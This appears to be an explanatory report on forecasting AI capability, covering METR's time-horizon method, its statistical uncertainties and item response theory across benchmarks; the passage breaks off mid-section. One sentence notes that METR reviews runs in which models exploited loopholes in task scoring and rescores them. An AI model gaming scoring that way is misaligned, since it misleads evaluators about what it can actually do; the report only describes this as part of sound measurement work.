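# Trading task difficulty against model generation in forecasts of AI capability

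## What it means to treat a harder task as an older model

Forecasts of AI capability estimate when AI systems will be able to do things they cannot yet do. Most quantitative forecasts start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers release new AI models every few months, and evaluators run them on the benchmarks, building a record of which models completed which tasks. This record is least useful for the hardest tasks, where forecasters need it most, because every model so far has failed them and the scores show no trend to extrapolate.

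Forecasters often predict progress on hard tasks from the trend on easier ones. Suppose models from two years ago failed at four-hour programming jobs and today's models usually complete them. A forecaster may then expect that models, which now fail at week-long jobs, will succeed at them in about two years. This reasoning treats a new model attempting a harder task as equivalent to an old model attempting an easier one. Some of the best-known work on the pace of AI progress depends on this equivalence, including the time-horizon chart from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. Whether the equivalence holds is an empirical question, and stating it exactly takes a little mathematics.

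### Success curves and log-odds

A model's success curve plots its probability of completing a task against the task's difficulty. The model attempts each of many tasks several times, because its output varies from run to run. The share of successful attempts at a task is an estimate of the model's probability of completing it. The curve starts near 100% for easy tasks and falls towards zero for hard ones.

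A convenient measure of difficulty is human time, the time a skilled person takes to complete the task. Human times run from seconds to days, so analysts usually take the base-2 logarithm, which rises by one with every doubling. On that scale, the step from 1 hour to 2 hours is as large as the step from 8 hours to 16.

Probabilities are awkward to add and subtract because they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Statisticians therefore convert them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Log-odds of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 correspond to probabilities of about 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. The same step in log-odds changes the probability less as it nears 0% or 100%. For example, going from 0 to 1 adds about 23 percentage points, but going from 2 to 3 adds only about 7.

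In these units the success curve becomes a straight line:

log-odds of success = ability − slope × log₂(human time)

Ability is a single number for how capable the model is. The slope is how fast the log-odds fall as difficulty rises, here per doubling of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses this formula, with one slope for all models, as the baseline for its reanalysis of METR's results. A forecast also needs a rule for how ability changes between model generations. The simplest rule is that ability rises by a fixed amount each month. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) includes this rule by adding a term proportional to the model's release date.

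The straight line is partly a convenience, but one can also derive it from simple assumptions about how models fail at long tasks. Mertens and colleagues suppose that a task is a chain of steps in which one fatal mistake spoils the result, and that the number of steps grows as a power of the time a human needs. The number of steps a model completes before its first fatal mistake varies from case to case around a value typical of that model. The model succeeds if it completes at least as many steps as the task requires. If the logarithm of the number it completes follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal, the formula above follows. The slope is then steep where longer tasks add many dependent steps, or where the number of steps the model completes varies little. A newer model that typically completes more steps has a higher ability and the same slope.

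### An invented example

Let the slope be 0.5 per doubling of human time and let ability rise by 0.125 a month. Measure human time in hours and set today's ability to 0, so that the best current model completes one-hour tasks half the time. The formula then gives these probabilities of success for the best model at each date:

| Human time of the task | Now | After 8 months | After 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
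| 1 hour | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 4 hours | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 16 hours | 12% | 27% | 50% |

Every diagonal from upper left to lower right is constant. A task four times as long is two doublings harder, which lowers the log-odds by 2 × 0.5 = 1. A model eight months newer has higher ability, which raises the log-odds by 8 × 0.125 = 1, so the two changes cancel. A 27% success rate could therefore come from today's model on a four-hour task or from a model eight months newer on a sixteen-hour task.

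The interchangeability assumption is that success depends only on ability minus difficulty, so a harder task has the same effect as an older model. Educational testers know the idea from the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who held that a comparison between two test-takers should not depend on which questions they answered. In the table, the model of eight months from now is ahead of today's by exactly one unit of log-odds on every task. The assumption can also hold for curves that aren't logistic. If the risk of a fatal mistake stays constant from step to step, the success curve has a somewhat different form, but it still depends on the difference between one number for the model and one for the task.

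The rate of exchange between tasks and months follows from the formula. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time of the tasks that it completes half the time. At that point the log-odds are 0, so ability equals slope × log₂(time horizon), and the logarithm of the horizon equals ability divided by slope. Each month it grows by the monthly rise divided by the slope. The horizon has doubled once its base-2 logarithm has grown by 1, and therefore

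doubling time = slope ÷ monthly rise in ability

In the example, the doubling time is 0.5 ÷ 0.125 = 4 months, so the 50% horizon grows from 1 hour to 4 hours in eight months. Horizons at other success rates grow at the same pace. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of about 1.4, so the 80% horizon is 2.8 doublings below the 50% horizon, at roughly 9 minutes today and 35 minutes in eight months. This is a parallel shift, since the whole curve moves right on the logarithmic scale without changing shape.

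Because the doubling time is a ratio, it can mislead when quoted alone. If both numbers in the example are divided by ten, to a slope of 0.05 and a monthly rise of 0.0125, the doubling time is still 4 months. But after 16 months, success on one-hour tasks has risen from 50% to only 55%, compared with 88% under the original numbers. Mertens and colleagues found a real case when they asked experienced workers to judge AI answers to thousands of text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. The success curve was about a quarter as steep as the one they obtained from METR's software tasks. The doubling time was only 2.7 months, yet success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to a little over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They call progress along such a flat curve a "rising tide" and progress along a steep one, where tasks go quickly from almost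 certain failure to almost certain success, a "crashing wave". For flat curves, they prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates, which is sensible because users would notice that change.

### Three claims in one assumption

As forecasters use it, the assumption combines three claims:

1. One scale of difficulty holds for all tasks and all models.
2. Successive success curves have the same slope.
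3. Ability rises at a steady rate.

Any of them can fail while the other two hold, and the damage to a forecast differs.

A single scale of difficulty assumes that the same tasks are hard for all models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) rate models and benchmarks on one such scale. They acknowledge that no single number captures what a model can do, but use one for simplicity. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall rating predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Which of two such tasks is harder therefore depends on the model.

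If a common scale of difficulty exists but human time measures it badly, the problem is less serious. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models, so lengthening a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 took much less progress than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They replace the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a fitted curve. A harder task can then still be treated as an older model, but doubling human time no longer corresponds to the same number of months at every task length. Corrections of this kind don't help when models differ in which tasks are hard for them.

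The claim about equal slopes matters most to anyone interested in reliability. Suppose that in eight months the 50% horizon has reached 4 hours, as in the table, but the slope has halved to 0.25. Success is then 62% on one-hour tasks and 38% on sixteen-hour tasks, compared with 73% and 27% if the slope had stayed the same. The 50% horizon has quadrupled, but the 80% horizon has shrunk from 9 minutes to 5, and a forecaster who tracked only the 50% horizon would miss that decline.

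METR's original formula, from Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives each model its own slope, so it leaves open whether all models share one. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives some support for a common slope. In one of its comparisons, a single slope for all models gave the best predictions for groups of tasks left out of the fit, though that may only mean that separate slopes are too noisy to estimate from so few tasks. The answer may also depend on what counts as a generation. In the job tasks studied by Mertens and colleagues, newer models had almost the same slope as older ones, but larger models had a steeper slope than smaller ones, with most of their advantage on short tasks.

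Converting differences in ability into dates relies on ability rising steadily. If it doesn't, the trade between tasks and models can still be sound, and only the predicted dates are wrong. If the monthly rise in the example doubles to 0.25 after the eighth month, sixteen-hour tasks reach 50% in month 12 instead of month 16, and the doubling time falls to 2 months. Real progress may have sped up in a similar way. Ho and colleagues estimate that the ability of the best models rose by an average of 0.55 of their units a year, but a line with one break fits a rise of 0.35 a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after it. Their method for finding such breaks also reported accelerations in 38% of simulated records that contained none, so the date and size of the change are less certain than they look.

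Past data may not settle which growth curve to extend, either. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Moss fitted several growth curves to ability in METR's results and found that steady and accelerating growth described the record about equally well. The choice between them matters more when forecasting longer tasks. For a 50% horizon of one working month, steady growth gave an average date of September 2028 and accelerating growth gave November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, the dates were July 2032 and December 2029.

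### What a forecaster gains

If all three claims hold, results on tasks that models sometimes complete are enough to predict when models will complete tasks that they now almost never complete. In the example, a working month of 167 hours is 7.4 doublings above today's one-hour horizon, so the best models will complete half of month-long tasks in about 7.4 × 4 = 30 months. Testing today's model directly on month-long tasks would not provide a comparable forecast. The model would succeed about once in forty attempts, and an evaluator would have to build a collection of these tasks and run many attempts just to distinguish that rate from zero.

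Kwa and colleagues made this calculation in 2025. Their longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and they extrapolated the trend since 2019 to estimate when models would reach a 50% horizon of one working month. Their central estimate was mid-2029.

The method is also much less sensitive to a uniform error in human times than to an error in the growth rate. If a forecaster has overstated every human time by a factor of two, the predicted date moves by one doubling time. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the difference with OpenAI's model o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, a one-month horizon would follow 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon adds 0.6 years to that wait, while doubling the doubling time adds another 4.8 years.

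A common scale also helps when a benchmark saturates, meaning that the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish them. Easy tasks can rank the older models and hard tasks the newer ones, and models of intermediate ability connect the two sets of results into one series.

Three methods apply the idea, and they measure difficulty and generation differently. The time-horizon method of Kwa and colleagues uses the logarithm of the time a task takes a human as difficulty, and release date as generation. The analyst plots each model's horizon against its release date and extends the line.

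Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates task difficulty and model ability together from the models' results on the tasks, without an outside measure of difficulty. Release date usually stands for generation here too, but researchers use it only after making these estimates, as when Ho and colleagues plot their estimated abilities against it.

Scaling laws measure a model's generation by its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. They commonly predict the model's loss (its error in predicting text) from compute and then its benchmark score from the loss, with a separate curve for each benchmark instead of a difficulty. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this method as ability minus difficulty. Ability rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and each question has a difficulty estimated from models'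 answers.

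## Measuring difficulty by human working time

METR's time-horizon method measures a task's difficulty by how long humans take to complete it. This scale is useful because a task's rating doesn't change when better models arrive, and because readers can understand hours of work without having seen the tasks.

### From tasks to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven hard problems in machine-learning research, each rated at eight hours. The other 66, called software atomic actions or SWAA, are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote them so that it could also measure models from before 2023, which fail at almost anything longer.

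A three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to rewrite parts of a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs on graphics chips, with the goal of a thirtyfold speed-up. A scoring program marks every answer. Each task is a single piece of work that people could not easily divide among themselves. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which METR would treat as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

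METR then times how long people take to do the tasks. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models. They know little about the project a task comes from, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

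A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. The mean leaves out failed attempts, which excludes a lot of evidence on the longer tasks, because only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable timed attempts and estimated the human time themselves.

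Each model then attempts every task about eight times, or six in METR's more recent evaluations. It works without human help, within limits on time and on how much text it may process. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with graded scores, an attempt succeeds if it reaches a threshold that represents human performance. METR's staff also look for attempts in which the model exploited a loophole in the scoring, and rescore them where necessary. Evaluating one model typically takes at least one to two weeks.

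METR then fits a logistic success curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = slope × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the human time of the task and h is the model's 50% time horizon. This is the earlier straight line, written with natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms. Dividing a slope per doubling by 0.69 gives the slope per natural-log unit. The values of h and the slope are fitted by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

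The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same equation. The log-odds of p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and solving for t gives

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/slope)

At a 50% success rate, the term in the first bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80%, the term equals one quarter, so a model with a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. With a slope of 0.5, the 80% horizon is one sixteenth as long. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies slopes of roughly 0.8 to 1.

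A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone, as readers often assume. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The success curve gives the chance of success on a task drawn at random from those of a given length, so it depends on which tasks METR happened to include. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model has an even chance on each two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

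The last step is to plot the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fit a straight line. In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for its o3. The line gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days, as it would if the success curve shifted without changing shape.

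To estimate how much chance affected these numbers, Kwa and colleagues randomly resampled their data 10,000 times, first by task family, then by task and then by attempt, and repeated the calculation each time. The doubling time was between 166 and 240 days in 95% of the samples. Individual models' horizons varied much more, but they varied together, because a sample with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon. The researchers were therefore more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon.

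### Longer tasks and a faster trend

The suite soon began to run short of tasks hard enough to test models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used in the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less. In January 2026 METR introduced version 1.1, which had 228 tasks in 79 families: 157 HCAST tasks, the same 66 very short tasks and five from RE-Bench. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

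The estimated pace of progress rose too. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that o3 lay above their long-run trend, and that models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. After version 1.1 appeared, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at tenfold a year, which means doubling every 3.6 months. The original seven-month doubling time implies growth of about 3.3-fold a year.

The extra tasks were soon insufficient. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

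METR published a larger revision in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, focus on abilities that matter for automating AI research. They also report a second index, MCI, fitted by a separate method. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks that call for judgment. The main results, reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), are that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

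That is about half the doubling time of the 2025 paper. The two figures come from different tasks and different models, so the change does not measure acceleration alone. The 2025 paper fitted one line to 2019 through 2025, and a line fitted only to the recent models would already have been steeper.

### Why a single horizon is so uncertain

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote a note for METR on how people misread its results. One example was Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote of having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Small differences between models therefore mean little, and Kwa thought it pointless to ask whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

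The interval was even wider for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twelve times the lower, a difference of about 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. The upper end is also more than twice as long as the longest task in version 1.1, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the data.

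The main reason is the shortage of long tasks. To locate a 50% horizon well, an analyst needs many tasks that the model usually completes and many that it usually fails. The suite had few tasks longer than Opus 4.6's horizon. Barry, who wrote METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, showed how much a handful of tasks could matter by repeating the analysis without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite and include all five RE-Bench tasks. For most models the 50% horizon moved by 5 to 10%. For Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

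The simplest explanation for this drop is that a few long tasks of one kind happened to suit Opus 4.6. The RE-Bench tasks reward repeated optimisation, at which the model was unusually good. On one of them, it succeeded on every attempt, while its predecessor had always failed. The drop could also suggest that the model had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks.

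#### Noise in human times

The human times are rough. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four human attempts at each task in version 1.1. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid measurement, often because too few people had succeeded. Cotra notes that estimates are more common among the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

Barry measured the errors by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing estimates with times that METR measured later. About 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of 4. Averaging several attempts reduces the error for timed tasks, but estimated tasks don't get this benefit. If the errors are independent, the geometric mean of four successful attempts falls within a factor of about 1.65 of the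 true length 80% of the time.

These errors add noise to the results and make the fitted success curve too flat. Some of the tasks labelled as the longest have human times that are too high. Because these tasks are easier than their labels suggest, models complete too many "long" tasks, and the 50% horizon of the best models is too high. Conversely, when a hard task's human time is too low, models fail where the curve should be near 100%, which lowers the 80% horizon.

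To correct for this, Barry added further random errors to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. The correction is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much error as the data already contained, the 50% horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. A cruder check, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%.

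#### Failures on very short tasks

Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and these failures have a surprisingly large effect on the fitted curve because maximum likelihood penalizes a confident wrong prediction far more than a cautious one. Suppose a steep curve predicts 99.9% success on ten-second tasks, but the model fails one attempt in ten. The failure lowers the log-likelihood by −ln(0.001), or 6.9. If the curve had predicted 90%, the failure would have lowered it by only 2.3 and the nine successes by about 0.1 each, for a total of 3.3. A curve that is flatter at the short end therefore fits better. Since a logistic curve has only one slope parameter, it also becomes flatter at the long end.

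Barry demonstrated this by replacing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. Conversely, Kwa points out that a model that does better on very hard tasks may have a shorter 80% horizon, because the curve has too few adjustable numbers to fit its top and bottom separately.

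For about a year, METR's own software made the problem worse by penalising steep slopes. Such a penalty is a form of regularisation, which statisticians use to stop a fit from following noise. METR treated the penalty as a mistake and corrected it on 3 March 2026. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The horizon for Opus 4.6, for example, fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to just under 12 hours. Among older models, the 80% horizons changed more.

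Barry also tried other curves. One capped the predicted chance of success at 99.5%, another gave all models the same slope, and others replaced the logistic formula with more flexible curves. For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices of curve changed the estimated 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Estimates for other models changed less because the suite contained more tasks near and above their horizons.

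The table shows how several of these changes affect Opus 4.6. The figures are rounded, and some come from working backwards from Barry's percentages.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| One slope for all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 10 min | 50 min |
| Corrected for noise in human times | 7 h 40 min | 1 h 15 min |
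| Corrected for noise, one slope for all models | 7 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Corrected for noise, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min | 1 h |

Every change lowers the 50% horizon, and most raise the 80% horizon. This suggests that the 12-hour estimate was too high, although nearly all the alternatives lie inside the published interval. The gap between the two horizons also looks exaggerated. It is a factor of ten with METR's method, but about five with a single slope for all models, with or without the correction for noise. Part of the apparent delay between 50% and 80% success therefore comes from how METR fitted the curve, which matters when forecasting when models will become reliable.

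A suite of this size is too small to measure horizons at higher success rates. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty for the measurement to work. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

### Why the doubling time is steadier

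An error that changes all human times by the same factor shifts every horizon but does not change the doubling time, and most of METR's choices in timing people have roughly this effect. Kwa gives the example that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would have made the average human times about 25% longer. Timing faster engineers would have made them shorter.

Errors that affect only the newest models have little effect on the trend over a long period. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes in version 1.1. Opus 4.6, released 35 months later, had a horizon of 12 hours, which is 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. Barry's noise-corrected figure for Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 38 minutes. This is more than a third lower, but it only reduces the number of doublings to 6.8 and lengthens the doubling time by less than a tenth, to 5.1 months.

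A fuller reanalysis came to a similar result. METR treats each human time as exactly known, but *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that someone gives up on after five hours probably takes longer than that. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

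The exception is an error that grows with the length of the task. For example, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and progress on them would look slower than it was. Kwa mentions a related worry from Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague, that a consistent error in the estimates could distort the acceleration METR saw in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no timed attempts.

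How much this error matters depends on the period. Kwa notes that the human times in the suite span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the error grew steadily to a factor of two over that range, it would add or remove one doubling in 13 and change the long-run doubling time by about 8%. But between o3 and Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, the horizon rose from 110 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, which is only 1.4 doublings. If the error grew to a factor of two within that range, it would account for most of the rise. The long-run trend is therefore much safer to use than a doubling time calculated from the last few models, although a forecaster who suspects that progress has recently sped up would prefer the recent figure.

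### Clean tasks and real work

Critics object to both the number and the kind of tasks. In the original suite, only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that the best models passed through during 2025. A developer whose model happened to be good at a few of those topics could gain a lot on the chart. Kwa accepted much of this. METR had prioritized the quality of tasks over their number because building them and timing people were both very expensive. Kwa thought 170 tasks were enough for the original purpose of estimating the rate of progress across several orders of magnitude, but that the lack of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem. The RE-Bench results for Opus 4.6 confirmed this two months later.

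Adding more tasks does less to answer the objection about the kind of tasks METR uses. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes how people share the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score the results of most of them. Ordinary jobs involve colleagues, unclear goals and years of background knowledge. METR itself warns on its results page that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

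Kwa and colleagues tested whether this difference affects the trend as well as the level. They scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work "messy", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length. But success rose over time at a similar pace in both groups, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

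METR also tested AI models on a small set of real changes to its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these changes as the code's maintainers did. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. At those ratios, a job that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. A time horizon therefore has to come with a description of the people whose working time it is based on. An employer who compares METR's figures with the hours of experienced staff will expect too much of the models.

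Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. Kwa cites follow-up research that found fairly similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a fair substitute for an engineer's hours, and Kwa had no explanation for the result.

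Training may add another bias. Developers train their models extensively on tasks that a program can grade, so any task METR can score automatically resembles their training tasks. Kwa argues that METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the developers do to avoid overstating the models' ability in real work.

By late 2026 critics could cite the AI companies' own data. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. For the same models at 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, Naam arrives at an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's.

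METR had not directly measured the horizons used in this comparison. Naam converted them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the common scale of Ho and colleagues, so errors in the conversion add to any real gap. METR's own results also give reason to expect some gap. If the companies count the time of employees who know the code, familiarity alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18, and messier tasks could widen the gap further.

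Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is more troubling for forecasts than a constant gap between clean tasks and real work, which would delay every date by the same amount. A widening gap means that the two have different doubling times. Kwa and colleagues' messiness test found no such difference, but it covered only models up to early 2025 and tasks that were still fairly tidy. Four months of data from one company cannot settle whether the gap is widening, though they are closer to the work that most forecasts are about.

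METR's November update partly tests such work. In one new task, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the evaluations. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

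## Estimating difficulty from the models' own results

Item response theory (IRT) infers how hard each task is from the models' own successes and failures, so it doesn't need METR's human timings, which are expensive and incomplete.

Examiners use item response theory (IRT) to compare people who sat different exams. A pupil with 70% on an easy exam may know less than one with 50% on a hard exam. IRT lets examiners place both pupils and all the questions on one scale, as long as the exams overlap. AI evaluators have the same problem, because few models have taken every benchmark.

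### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

The simplest form of IRT is Georg Rasch's model:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

This is the success curve from the start of the report, with an unknown difficulty for each task in place of human time. The analyst estimates these difficulties from the models' results.

The Rasch model formalizes the first two claims of the interchangeability assumption. Each task has one difficulty that applies to every AI model, which is the single-scale claim. Each AI model's log-odds of success fall by 1 for every unit of difficulty, so success curves can differ only by a parallel shift. The formula contains no dates, so it does not include the third claim, steady growth.

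The two-parameter model gives each task a slope of its own:

log-odds of success = slope × (ability − difficulty)

Testers call this slope the task's discrimination. Letting it differ between tasks usually fits real results better, but it weakens the first claim. Suppose task A has difficulty 0 and slope 2, and task B has difficulty 0.5 and slope 0.5. A weak model with ability −1 succeeds at A 12% of the time and at B 32%. A strong model with ability 2 succeeds at A 98% of the time and at B 68%. Task A is therefore harder than B for the weak model but easier for the strong one. Trading a harder task for an older model then works only among tasks with similar slopes.

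These slopes belong to tasks, whereas METR's formula gives each model a slope. But if harder tasks tend to have gentler slopes, newer models will have flatter success curves even without slopes of their own.

Some testers prefer the Rasch model even where it fits less well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, attributes the Rasch model's special status partly to total scores being sufficient. If the Rasch model is true, the number of tasks an AI model completes captures everything the results can show about its ability, regardless of which tasks it completed. The two-parameter model gives more weight to success at tasks with steeper slopes.

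### Three models and three tasks

A small invented example shows how the estimates come out of the success rates. The log-odds are in brackets.

| Model | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% (0) | 27% (−1) | 5% (−3) |
| Middle | 73% (1) | 50% (0) | 12% (−2) |
| New | 88% (2) | 73% (1) | 27% (−1) |

If we set the difficulty of task B to 0, each model's ability equals its log-odds on B, which is −1 for the old model, 0 for the middle model and 1 for the new model. The difficulty of any other task is a model's ability minus its log-odds on that task. For task A, this is −1 − 0 = −1 using the old model, 0 − 1 = −1 using the middle model and 1 − 2 = −1 using the new model. For task C, the same subtraction gives 2 for every model.

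The Rasch model reproduces the table's nine success rates with only three abilities and two difficulties, but the models' results could have implied different difficulties for the same task. If the new model had succeeded at task C only 12% of the time, its results would have put the difficulty at 3, while the other two models' results put it at 2. Real success rates come from a few attempts and never agree this closely, so analysts choose the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table.

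Setting task B's difficulty to 0 was arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave the differences between them, and so the predictions, unchanged. An ability of 2 is therefore not twice an ability of 1, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The unit is also arbitrary. In the two-parameter model, an analyst can double all the abilities and difficulties and halve all the slopes without changing any prediction.

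Because tasks and models share a scale, the analyst can also estimate results missing from the table. Suppose the old model took only tasks A and B, and the new model took only B and C. Their results on B put the new model 2 units ahead. The new model's result on C puts that task at a difficulty of 2. The old model's log-odds on C should then be −1 − 2 = −3, which is a success rate of 5%, as in the full table.

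A third model can also link two models that have no task in common. Suppose the old model took only A and the new model took only C, but the middle model took both. The middle model is 1 unit ahead of the old model on A and 1 unit behind the new model on C, so the new model is again 2 units ahead of the old one. Each extra link adds error. If no chain of shared tasks and models connects two sets of results, their relative positions cannot be determined.

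### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and Google DeepMind, used the two-parameter formula to link benchmarks that span several years of progress. They treated each benchmark as one task because developers often publish only an average score, not results for each question. A benchmark's difficulty is then the capability at which a model scores 50%.

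A benchmark's slope depends on how much its questions differ in difficulty. According to the essay *A benchmark is a sensor*, a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard separates models sharply, but only over a narrow range of capability. Questions that vary widely in difficulty cover a wide range, but there are few at each level, so the results are noisier.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since such models do little to link the benchmarks together. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65.

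To give these numbers a meaning, they compared them with METR's time horizons. Capability tracked the logarithm of the horizon closely (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and the conversion is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

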